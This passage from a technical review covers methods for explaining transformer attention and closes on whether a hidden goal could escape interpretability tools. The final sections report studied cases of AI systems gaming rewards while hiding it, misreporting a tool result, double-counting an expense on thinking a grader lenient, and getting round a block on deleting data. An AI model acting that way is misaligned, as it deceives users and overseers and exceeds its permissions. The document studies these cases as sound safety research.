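An even simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of the attention layer. This leaves the attention patterns unchanged, and training is easier because it needs only one token position at a time. But the heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt, and the feature's activations show where information arrives but not where it came from. Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multi-token transcoders for these reasons.

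Neither method can explain why a head attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns come ready-made from the model.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

OpenMOSS's method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of heads that each copy only one number. For Lorsa head $h$,

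$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

The head computes its attention pattern $A^h$ from its own queries and keys, as an ordinary head does. It reads one number from each token, averages these numbers and writes the result in a fixed direction $w_O^h$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at a position contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and the original layer's output.

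The individual terms $A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j)$ make up the "z pattern", which shows how much each earlier token contributed to the head's activation. The z pattern is more informative than the attention pattern, since a head can attend to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
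| Distinct Lorsa QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original attention parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

In Lorsa, 64 heads share each QK circuit in the smaller model, and 128 do in the larger one. Ideally, every head would have its own simple QK circuit. But performance fell sharply when the researchers gave Lorsa's queries and keys fewer dimensions than those in the original heads. It also fell when Lorsa had fewer QK circuits than the original layer had heads. The first result supports the view that many attention jobs are high-rank, although a better training method might find simpler circuits.

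Lorsa heads are less independent than they look because groups of them share a QK circuit. Each group closely resembles an ordinary attention head with a sparsity limit on what it copies. Some groups contain related heads, but others have no clear theme, so a shared circuit may still serve several functions.

### What Lorsa heads do

He et al. found Lorsa versions of many known kinds of head, including induction heads and successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". One induction head in Pythia specialises in the word "you". Its attention scores come mainly from matching the current word with the word before an earlier "you", such as "thank" or "with".

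In Llama, a group of heads handles arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three others identify 62 similarly. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction heads that match characters within tokens.

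The researchers compared interpretability more systematically by having GPT-4o write an explanation of each head and then use that explanation to predict the head's behaviour on other text. Across 24 comparisons on Pythia, Lorsa scored higher than a sparse autoencoder of the same size in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in the other 15.

He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads it takes to account for at least 90% of each Lorsa head. For about half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia, one original head was enough. About a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. (The paper's main text gives a lower figure, saying that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads.)

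These figures don't meet the standard that Luger and colleagues set for attention superposition. The Lorsa head for "you", for instance, draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are recognisable induction heads and may do the same job. To confirm superposition, researchers would need to find a Lorsa head with a clear job that none of the contributing heads appears to do.

Lorsa can also split one function among several heads. In Pythia, it produces separate heads for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger and colleagues attribute this to the design, since a Lorsa head can write in only one direction and general copying requires many. Multi-token transcoders and autoencoders have the same limitation. If a model had one general rule for attending to scoring information, any of these methods might represent it as dozens of narrow rules.

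Most Lorsa heads are inactive, which wastes most of the computation. OpenMOSS later traced this mainly to attention outputs varying along relatively few dimensions, and proposed a better way to initialise training. Lorsa's errors also resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same layers, so the two methods may miss the same things.

### Attention and MLP features in one graph

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models. These have a sparse substitute for every MLP and attention layer, so a graph can show each movement of information between tokens as its own node rather than only as part of an edge.

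The public version, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, makes such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. One set of Lorsa modules on the site has about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active at each token. Selecting a Lorsa node shows its z patterns and the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention score, both individually and in pairs. On a prompt like "Aunt Sally", such a graph could in principle show an induction node that copies "Sally" and the feature match that made it attend there.

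The graph's usefulness depends on how closely the substitutes follow the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction (how well a substitute reproduces a layer's output) from replacement (how well the whole substitute model predicts the original model's output). He et al. measure reconstruction and report that Lorsa leaves about 11% of the variance in attention outputs unexplained. Neuronpedia's page reports neither measure for the complete replacement model.

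Lorsa heads are also hard to link across layers. In their 2025 paper, He and colleagues say they tried and failed to find Lorsa heads that affect each other's queries or keys, as the heads in the induction circuit do. In the 2026 version, they report replacing every layer of a toy transformer and finding clean circuits, but doing this in a large language model is much harder.

### A test on chess

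The most detailed published use of Lorsa alongside transcoders is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Leela Chess Zero, which treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens.

Chess has exact rules, so the researchers could check many of their labels automatically. For example, they labelled one Lorsa feature as marking the squares the player's own knight can move to. In their sample, it was active only on such squares, and on 61% of them. Three chess players also rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. Lorsa features averaged 3.73, compared with 4.15 for transcoder features and 2.05 for single MLP neurons.

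Their graphs don't use frozen attention. To draw an edge, they remove a feature's contribution from the residual stream, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the relative change in a later feature:

$$\text{effect of } f \text{ on } g = \frac{a_g^{\text{after}} - a_g^{\text{before}}}{a_g^{\text{before}}}$$

The edge therefore includes any effect the first feature has by changing where later heads attend. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these effects don't add up to the later feature's activation, and each feature requires a separate run of the model.

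In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The model gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for another capture. Lin and colleagues traced part of the problem to features for defending White's g2 pawn, which the model seemed to overvalue.

This is good evidence that the features affect the move, because the researchers changed them inside the original model. It is much weaker evidence about Lorsa's QK circuits, because removing a Lorsa head's output tests whether that output matters, not whether the original model attends for the same reason as the Lorsa head.

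### Keeping, mixing or relearning the pattern

The methods differ most in how they treat the attention pattern.

| Method | Attention pattern | What it can explain about the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on attention outputs | Kept from the model | Nothing |
| Multi-token transcoder | Mixed from the model's own heads | Which heads' patterns a feature uses |
| Attention replacement layer | Relearned, with a penalty on rank | Why its own heads attend |
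| Lorsa | Relearned at full rank, with shared QK circuits | Why its own heads attend |

A replacement that learns its own attention pattern gives a researcher one attention score to explain, even when several of the model's heads share the job. Each original head's score may mix that job with others, so a list of feature pairs for a single head could be misleading. A replacement with its own QK circuit can also predict how attention would change on a new prompt. If someone changed the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", Lorsa would compute new patterns itself, whereas a multi-token transcoder would need to take them from the original model.

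Lorsa's training compares only outputs, so a Lorsa head can attend for a different reason than the model does. In the scoring note example, three different rules produced the same attention pattern on the original prompt. If the training data contained only prompts like that one, Lorsa could learn the recency rule when the model had a standing preference, and still reproduce the model's output perfectly. The difference would appear only on prompts where the note came first.

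More varied training data would rule out many such mistakes, but probably not those in unusual situations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even when a transcoder's outputs have only a small error, there is no known limit on the error in the connections that researchers read from its weights. A list of feature pairs from Lorsa's QK circuits has the same weakness.

Researchers can test such a list by suppressing one of the key-side features in the original model. If the explanation is right, the output of the real attention layer should change as Lorsa predicts. Kamath and colleagues could suppress features in an original head's QK circuit alone, but no part of the model corresponds exactly to a Lorsa head, so this test is harder to do cleanly. The feature's other effects would have to be small or accounted for separately.

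He and colleagues also tested Lorsa with the model's own query and key weights held fixed. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned new weights from scratch and 11.2% when it started from the originals and could change them. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't contain. But the original layer produces its output exactly with those weights, so the improvement may only compensate for the limits on what Lorsa heads can copy. Someone who mainly wants to know why the model attended where it did might reasonably accept an extra percentage point of error to keep the real QK circuits, although those circuits would still mix several jobs.

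## Splitting query and key weights, and training for sparse attention

Researchers can try to explain attention without a learned replacement by splitting the model's own query and key weights into simpler parts, or by retraining the model until its attention is simple enough to follow.

### Pieces of weight that a model can do without

Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices inside a small language model into rank-one pieces:

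$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions. An extra term holds the remainder, so the pieces and this term always sum to the original matrix.

Many different sets of pieces would add up to the same matrix. The researchers' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), chooses between them with a removal test. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply every piece by a number $m_c$ that can lie anywhere in the range

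$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and require the model's predictions to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can keep its full strength, lose part of it or disappear. Some of the combinations are random, and an optimiser picks others to do as much damage as it can. A penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 along some direction and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the result by 3, so both count as important.

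The model has four layers with six heads each. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and about 205 mattered at an average token. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features at every dictionary size. VPD may therefore be less likely to break one general selection rule into dozens of narrow ones.

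### Attention scores as pairs of pieces

Substituting the pieces for a head's query and key weights turns its attention score into a sum over pairs:

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} \left(x_i \cdot v^Q_c\right)\left(u^{Q,h}_c \cdot R_{i-j}\, u^{K,h}_{c'}\right)\left(v^K_{c'} \cdot x_j\right)$$

The first factor is how strongly the attending position activates query piece $c$, and the last is how strongly the attended position activates key piece $c'$. The middle factor is how strongly head $h$ pairs the two pieces. It depends on the distance between the positions because the matrix $R$ rotates queries and keys. This resembles a list of feature pairs, but the pairs come from the weights, so they are the same on every prompt.

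The directions that the pieces read are also the same for every head, so one pair of query and key pieces can affect the attention scores of several heads. Suppose "is" activates a query piece with a strength of 2, and "it" activates a key piece with a strength of 1.5. If one head pairs the two pieces with a factor of 1 and another with a factor of 0.3, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 0.9 to the second's.

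The model's second attention layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs. A person could look through all of them, unlike the hundreds of millions of feature pairs per head in the much larger Gemma 2 2B.

### Rules shared by several heads

The two largest pieces in that layer's query and key matrices are important on about 97% and 99.8% of tokens. These two pieces interact most strongly at short distances, which makes the layer's heads attend to recent tokens. If the distance between tokens made no difference, the interaction would add a similar amount to most attention scores, and softmax would largely cancel it.

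To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally had a lot of it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that one mechanism produces previous-token attention in several heads. Weak evidence suggests that the heads read different information from the tokens they attend to. The researchers don't call this attention superposition, because they reserve the term for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads.

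The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". The query piece is almost always active, so this pair consistently increases attention to boundaries between phrases or sentences. VPD represents this effect as an ordinary pair of pieces, while a dictionary method might leave it in a bias term.

A more selective rule detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is" or "seems". One query piece responds to these verbs, and one key piece responds to "it". The pair acts mainly in one head and slightly in another. The query piece is strongly active on most linking verbs but usually has an effect only after words like "it" or "there". In "she is", no key matches, so the query piece has little effect.

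The rule is crude, since a verb late in a text can make the head attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A second key piece, which responds to "there", "here" and "it", has an overlapping function. The researchers worked out both rules mostly from the weights and example texts, and don't report removing these pairs to see how attention changes.

VPD can also show one attention step helping to cause another. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. In this prompt's graph, second-layer attention brings information about the opening bracket to "v", where it helps activate a third-layer query for opening brackets and similar marks. A graph with frozen attention would omit this link.

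Removing what either layer's attention writes at "v" cuts the probability of the closing bracket to about 0.02, so both steps clearly matter. But these removals don't test whether the first step acts through the second step's query, as the graph suggests it does.

### How reliable the pieces are

With all its pieces, the split model predicts text almost as well as the original. With only the pieces marked as important, it predicts about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training, so those pieces miss a lot of what the original learned.

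The removal test also fails if the search for harmful combinations goes on long enough. The table gives the divergence between the weakened model's predictions and the original's, where 0 means they are identical.

| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 is substantial, since it means that words the original model would produce get, on a geometric average, about 44% of their original probability. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could be much more robust, but they don't aim for perfect robustness. An optimiser can combine the tiny effects of many unused pieces in ways that would never matter in practice, and a description that included all those effects would be very long.

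The researchers also point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from their attribution graphs alone, because the graphs reduce each softmax or MLP neuron to a single number that is valid only near the values on the prompt being analyzed.

### Finding the signals that make a head attend

ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues use to explain attention weights after softmax, needs neither a dictionary nor any training. It starts by splitting a head's QK matrix into its singular directions:

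$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each direction $u_k$ on the query side has one partner $v_k$ on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. A candidate signal is what one earlier part of the model, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of these directions. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates on each side.

ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidates first and usually stops when the attention weight falls below 2.5 times an equal share. At the 15th token, an equal share would be 0.067, so it would stop once the weight fell below about 0.17. The removed candidates become edges in a graph, and ACC++ then repeats this process to explain the attention of the heads that wrote them. All the data comes from one run of the model.

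The researchers tested ACC++ on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, with tasks that require choosing a name, a later year or a pronoun. Most signals used only one direction. Removing a signal is bound to lower the attention weight, because the method selects signals for that effect, so a better test is whether they affect the model's answers. On the name task, removing or strengthening the signals changed performance much more than doing the same to random signals, even though these edits barely changed the residual stream.

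A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a second step checked whether the description fitted the texts that activated the signal better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, the largest model. The test is easy to pass, since it only separates meaningful signals from noise.

The method also assumes that singular directions match the features a head responds to. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tests this assumption in a toy model where the features can be observed directly. It finds that the directions and features line up well, and proves that they should under certain conditions. But singular directions are always at right angles to each other, and these experiments mostly concern heads that respond to fewer pairs of features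 than they have dimensions. A head that responds to more pairs than that might not have a separate direction for each.

ACC++ doesn't trace signals back through MLPs. If an MLP wrote the signal that made a head attend, the graph shows this but not what caused the MLP to write it.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) describe another method that needs only one run in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. It treats the attention weights as constants, but gives credit to the parts of the model that built the query and the key as well as the value. They checked it on heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in the name task. Earlier experiments had shown that one group of heads steers these copying heads through their queries. That group appeared among the inputs to the queries in every test, with a median rank of 1, but among the inputs to the keys in only 48% of tests, with a median rank of 10.

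However, credit isn't the same as causal effect. Parts of the model's first layer got high credit on every prompt, even when the prompt no longer contained the task. Comparing prompts with and without the task helps identify the parts that matter for it.

### Comparing keys that match with keys that don't

A researcher who already suspects what a head is looking for can use the method of Lee and colleagues. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts and separate the keys that match the query in some respect from those that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

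$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose a head with two dimensions looks for fruit. The query is (2, 1) on half the prompts and (2, −1) on the rest, so its average is (2, 0). Fruit words have the key (1, 3) and other words have the key (−1, 3). The averages and their difference are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

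The largest entry, 6, disappears because all the keys share it. The remaining 4 shows that the head detects fruit along the first dimension of both the query and the key. In a real head, the singular directions of $\Delta C$ show which parts of the queries and keys the match uses, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it uses.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads that they had trained to match two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both properties. When the head was too small, it represented the two in shared dimensions, and the method no longer gave the right numbers.

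They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In filter heads, which pick out items such as the fruit in a list, each of the five categories they examined used a single dimension. They swapped only these five dimensions between the keys of a matching word and a non-matching word. Much of the attention moved to the non-matching word, far more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the matching word, so the heads must also use something else.

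In another task, the prompt places nine objects in labelled boxes and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the answer from the order the objects appeared in or from the word "jam" itself. The researchers found a component with two or three dimensions for order and a separate one, usually with nine or ten, for the word. Swapping either component between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order component also worked for objects the researchers hadn't used to find it, so it wasn't specific to particular words.

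With these components, they could divide the query into parts for order, for the word and for everything else, $q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{word}} + q_{\text{rest}}$. Each position's score then splits in the same way:

$$s_j = q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j$$

The last term measures the part of the score that the two components don't explain. In the published example, the split also reveals mistakes that the final attention weights might not show. One wrong box gets a high contribution for order, and another gets a high contribution for the word.

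The main drawback is that researchers have to know what to look for. Someone who suspected that a head favours scoring notes could compare notes that apply to the answer with notes that don't, but the method wouldn't reveal a preference nobody thought to test.

### Training a model to attend to fewer words

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead. They add a gate to every possible link between two positions in a head. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key:

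$$P(\text{open}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

The head multiplies its usual attention weights by the gates, so a closed gate blocks all information. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit. If the error rises above the limit, training penalises open gates less until the error falls back below it.

Gates make the value of each attention score matter, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If two words had scores of −5 and −7, softmax alone would give the first a weight of 0.88 (ignoring the constant by which models first divide the scores). But the first word's gate would be open less than 1% of the time, so the head would usually copy nothing. An ordinary head must attend to something, so it often attends to the first token of the text when it has nothing to copy. The retrained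 GPT-2 almost stopped doing this in its later layers.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Prediction error after (target) | 3.50 | 2.29 |

The increases in error mean that GPT-2 assigns the correct next word about 2% less probability, on a geometric average, and OLMo about 4% less. OLMo's results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. A retrained one-billion-parameter Llama model also matched an ordinary version at finding facts in texts of up to 8,192 tokens, though the researchers consider this result preliminary.

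To see whether attention had become easier to explain, they trained cross-layer transcoders on both the original and the retrained GPT-2 and drew ten attribution graphs. For each edge, they measured how much each head, and each link between two positions in a head, contributed. Accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. The time needed for one graph fell from hours to minutes.

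On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which features affected each query and key. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affected the keys, while features for bracketed text affected the queries. They consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although in Haiku the "opposite" features affected the queries.

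The retrained model doesn't work quite like the original. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the method, but it makes an explanation of the retrained model weak evidence about the original. Anyone who wants to rely on such an explanation should therefore use the retrained model in practice too.

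They suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights. That might also make it easier to see how a model computes the queries and keys that open its gates.

### Explaining one prompt or many

These methods differ in how widely their explanations apply.

| Method | Largest model tested | What one explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters | A pair of pieces on any prompt |
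| ACC++ | Gemma-2 2B | One prompt |
| Contrastive covariances (the method of Lee and colleagues) | Llama 3.1-8B | Prompts for one kind of task |
| Sparse attention with attribution graphs | GPT-2 | One prompt, in the retrained model |

An explanation of one prompt can fail on another that looks almost the same. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare how GPT-2 small completes two sentences. In one, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Because of this signal, a later head attends from the final "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name.

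In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so that signal would point to the wrong person. The same head still finds the answer, but using vaguer signals about parallel structure. The combined signals that shape its query in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

Across 15 wordings, GPT-2's graphs formed two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's graphs grouped by wording instead, so a change that makes no difference in one model may matter in another. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the graphs grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so a sentence and its translation relied on partly different signals.

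Weight pieces avoid some of this problem because they stay the same from prompt to prompt, but an explanation built from them can still be too narrow. After "The princess lost", the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Using only six pieces raises this to 0.895 because it leaves out the pieces that promote other words. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

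The six pieces are not a complete explanation, although this makes them look like one. When an optimiser chose which of the omitted pieces to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph built to withstand this kind of test needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. In both graphs, attention carries information from "princess" to "lost" indicating that the subject is female. The larger graph also includes the query and key pieces involved, which are active on almost every token. The model therefore apparently attended to "princess" largely because it was the previous word, not because it refers to a woman.

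Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build general explanations by combining those for single prompts. If the pieces in set $S_1$ explain the output on prompt $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain another prompt, then adding the second set should not disturb the first explanation:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1)$$

A lookup table with a separate piece for every prompt would fail this test, because the pieces for other prompts would interfere. VPD trains its pieces to pass the test, but the researchers don't yet know whether the pieces are robust enough for explanations to add up in this way.

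## Could a goal go unseen in query-key computation?

The methods for explaining attention each cover a single prompt, a single kind of task or a fairly small model, so a goal that worked through attention might still escape them. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Pursuing a goal partly consists in choosing which parts of the context to act on.
2. In a transformer, attention scores largely make that choice.
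3. The rule behind the scores can sit in weights or biases, with no active feature of its own.
4. An attribution graph shows the result of the rule but not the rule.
5. No other check would reveal it.

Most of this holds at least in part, but the claim about other checks is too strong.

### Goals and the choice of context

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy test in which a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for even answers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

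Raising the reward also made even answers more likely. Goal-relevant selection should look like this, with a piece of text gaining influence as more depends on it. But small changes to the prompt altered the result, and it didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The researchers also didn't trace which attention heads were involved.

A goal can also affect a model's answer when there is little context to select from. A model trained to please reward models answers "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and that prompt is only two short sentences long. Selecting context matters much more for an agent that has to weigh instructions, documents and tool output.

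### What happens after attention

Attention scores determine how much of each passage reaches a given position, but a later MLP can amplify or discard what arrives. Suppose a head brings 2.5 units of information from a scoring note, and an MLP neuron then computes

$$\text{ReLU}(2.5 + 2g - 3)$$

where $g$ is the activation of a "graded answer" feature. If $g$ is 1, the neuron outputs 1.5. If $g$ is 0, it outputs nothing. The head attends to the note equally in both cases, but the note affects the answer only when someone will grade it.

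An ordinary attribution graph could show this kind of selection. A transcoder feature that imitated the neuron would have edges from both the note and "graded answer". If "graded answer" instead acted through the head's query, the graph would have no edge for it. So the argument applies only to the part of the selection that happens in attention.

The size of that part seems to vary. Haiku answered quiz questions badly after users stated a harmful purpose, and suppressing one feature in the queries of some heads worked as well as suppressing it everywhere. Most of the feature's effect therefore came through attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the residual stream encodes which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow, and shifting the stream along one direction changes which one it follows.

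Even when attention heads determine the final choice, as in the quiz, they often compare things that earlier layers computed. An explanation of the heads alone may therefore leave out the most important step.

### A rule without a feature of its own

Some selection rules are at least partly in the weights. The quiz heads that Kamath and colleagues studied favour correct answers through the constant part of their queries, even when no quiz feature is active. The heads that check whether "yellow" fits "banana" also reveal something about their rule without any features. Suppose the query-key matrix $M$ only stretches some direction $v$, by a factor $\lambda$. If $v$ is present at both positions, it contributes

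$$v^\top M v = \lambda\,\|v\|^2$$

to the attention score. A positive $\lambda$ makes the head attend to matches, and a negative one makes it avoid them. Kamath and colleagues found that these factors, the eigenvalues of $M$, are mostly positive in the heads that respond to plausible statements and mostly negative in those that respond to mismatches.

However, to favour scoring notes, an attention head needs something in the residual stream that distinguishes them from other text. Researchers have often been able to read such criteria, including "correct answer", signs of harm in a request, and whether a list item is a fruit. But these examples can't show how common unreadable criteria are, because the methods find readable ones more easily.

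Knowing what an attention head selects for also doesn't guarantee that we can find a goal, since the head can attend more to notes about scoring even if the model doesn't represent wanting a high score.

It is easiest to imagine a goal going unseen in query-key computation if the goal is a fixed habit. A model with a more flexible goal, one that could pick out whatever affects its reward in unfamiliar situations, would have to work out which passages are relevant. The intermediate results would have to be somewhere in the residual stream, so a flexible goal should leave more traces than a habit. This is an inference from how transformers work, and nobody is known to have tested it. The traces could still end up in error nodes or in features with misleading labels.

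### The graph of a model with a hidden goal

The best-documented case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to please reward models. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the study listed 52 biases, and the developers then trained the model to act on 47 of them. They also penalised it for mentioning these biases. The model began to act on the other five too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

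Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the invented documents but no dialogues with an assistant. The bias feature, which was active in all 100 test dialogues, was active in that text almost only in passages that mentioned the study or its biases. When the researchers removed the dialogue format from the 100 prompts, the feature was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the prompts without the format.

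The researchers then drew graphs for three biased answers:

- **A poem with an extra verse about itself.** The bias features got their input mainly from features for the dialogue format and for AI. Together with poetry features, they activated features for adding something to a finished text, and some of these promoted the words "And now".
- **A list of law schools.** The model ended the list by urging the reader to call the emergency services or to vote. Bias features and law features jointly promoted these endings. In 50 samples, 42% mentioned calling 911 and 56% mentioned voting. After the researchers suppressed the bias features, the figures were 6% and 0%.
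- **Chocolate in soup.** The path from the bias features to "Chocolate" was weak. Stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

These graphs succeed in showing the goal as a cause of the model's answers, but they don't show whether it also influenced attention. In the law example, attention heads had to move information about law from the question to the end of the answer. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so the bias features could have directed heads towards the word "law" without any edge showing it.

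If the bias features were about equally active at every position, softmax would cancel their effect through the keys, so any such influence probably came through the queries. To test this, researchers could suppress the bias features only in the queries, let attention change, and check whether the heads still attended to "law". The published tests measured changes in the answer, not in attention.

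The soup example is the closest thing to evidence that a goal can leave behind a rule with no feature of its own. Lindsey and colleagues think that training built in a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate alongside the more general goal. The habit works mostly through ordinary cooking features, so someone who saw only those features would have little reason to suspect a hidden goal. If training can build such a habit into a model's answers, it might also build one into a head's query and key weights.

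The goal was also easier to find because the transcoder's training data contained the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for the same model on generic text. This autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An idea can therefore be present in a model but missing from the features researchers use to inspect it.

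### Attribution graphs in alignment assessments

Anthropic has used attribution graphs to assess a commercial model before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to an arithmetic problem. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the right answer. Some of the active features were related to deception, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

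The graph contained two competing paths. The weaker one ran from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output. The stronger one ran from an "ends in 91" feature in the user's question, where the model had already worked out the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to its own earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive.

The graph supports the first half of this conclusion much better than the second. It shows that the model gave more weight to its own answer than to the tool's, but not why. The heads may simply favour numbers that the model has marked as correct, or something about the situation may have turned attention away from the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the system prompt said the user couldn't see the tool's output, although it also told the model to report results accurately. An intention to deceive could have worked by directing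 attention to the earlier answer, so finding that attention went there doesn't rule out such an intention.

The better evidence against deliberate deception is that descriptions of the model's activations referred to deception at the wrongly reported number but not at the tokens before it. This suggests that the model registered the discrepancy only as it gave the answer, though it could still have had an intention that the descriptions missed.

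For its graph method, the system card cites the paper that introduced QK attributions, but its account of this case includes no QK attributions. A list of the feature pairs that contributed to the two attention scores might have distinguished a general preference for correct answers from a response to the hidden tool output.

Anthropic's later assessments have used other methods. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases its analysis of the model's internals entirely on natural-language descriptions of activations. An AI investigator read these descriptions for transcripts that monitoring systems had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model double-counted a receipt in an expense audit while its activations suggested the thought "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader.

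In another transcript, the model got around a block on deleting data. The descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved this, but the user hadn't. Attention can't have copied an approval that wasn't in the text, so harmful behaviour doesn't always come from choosing the wrong passage.

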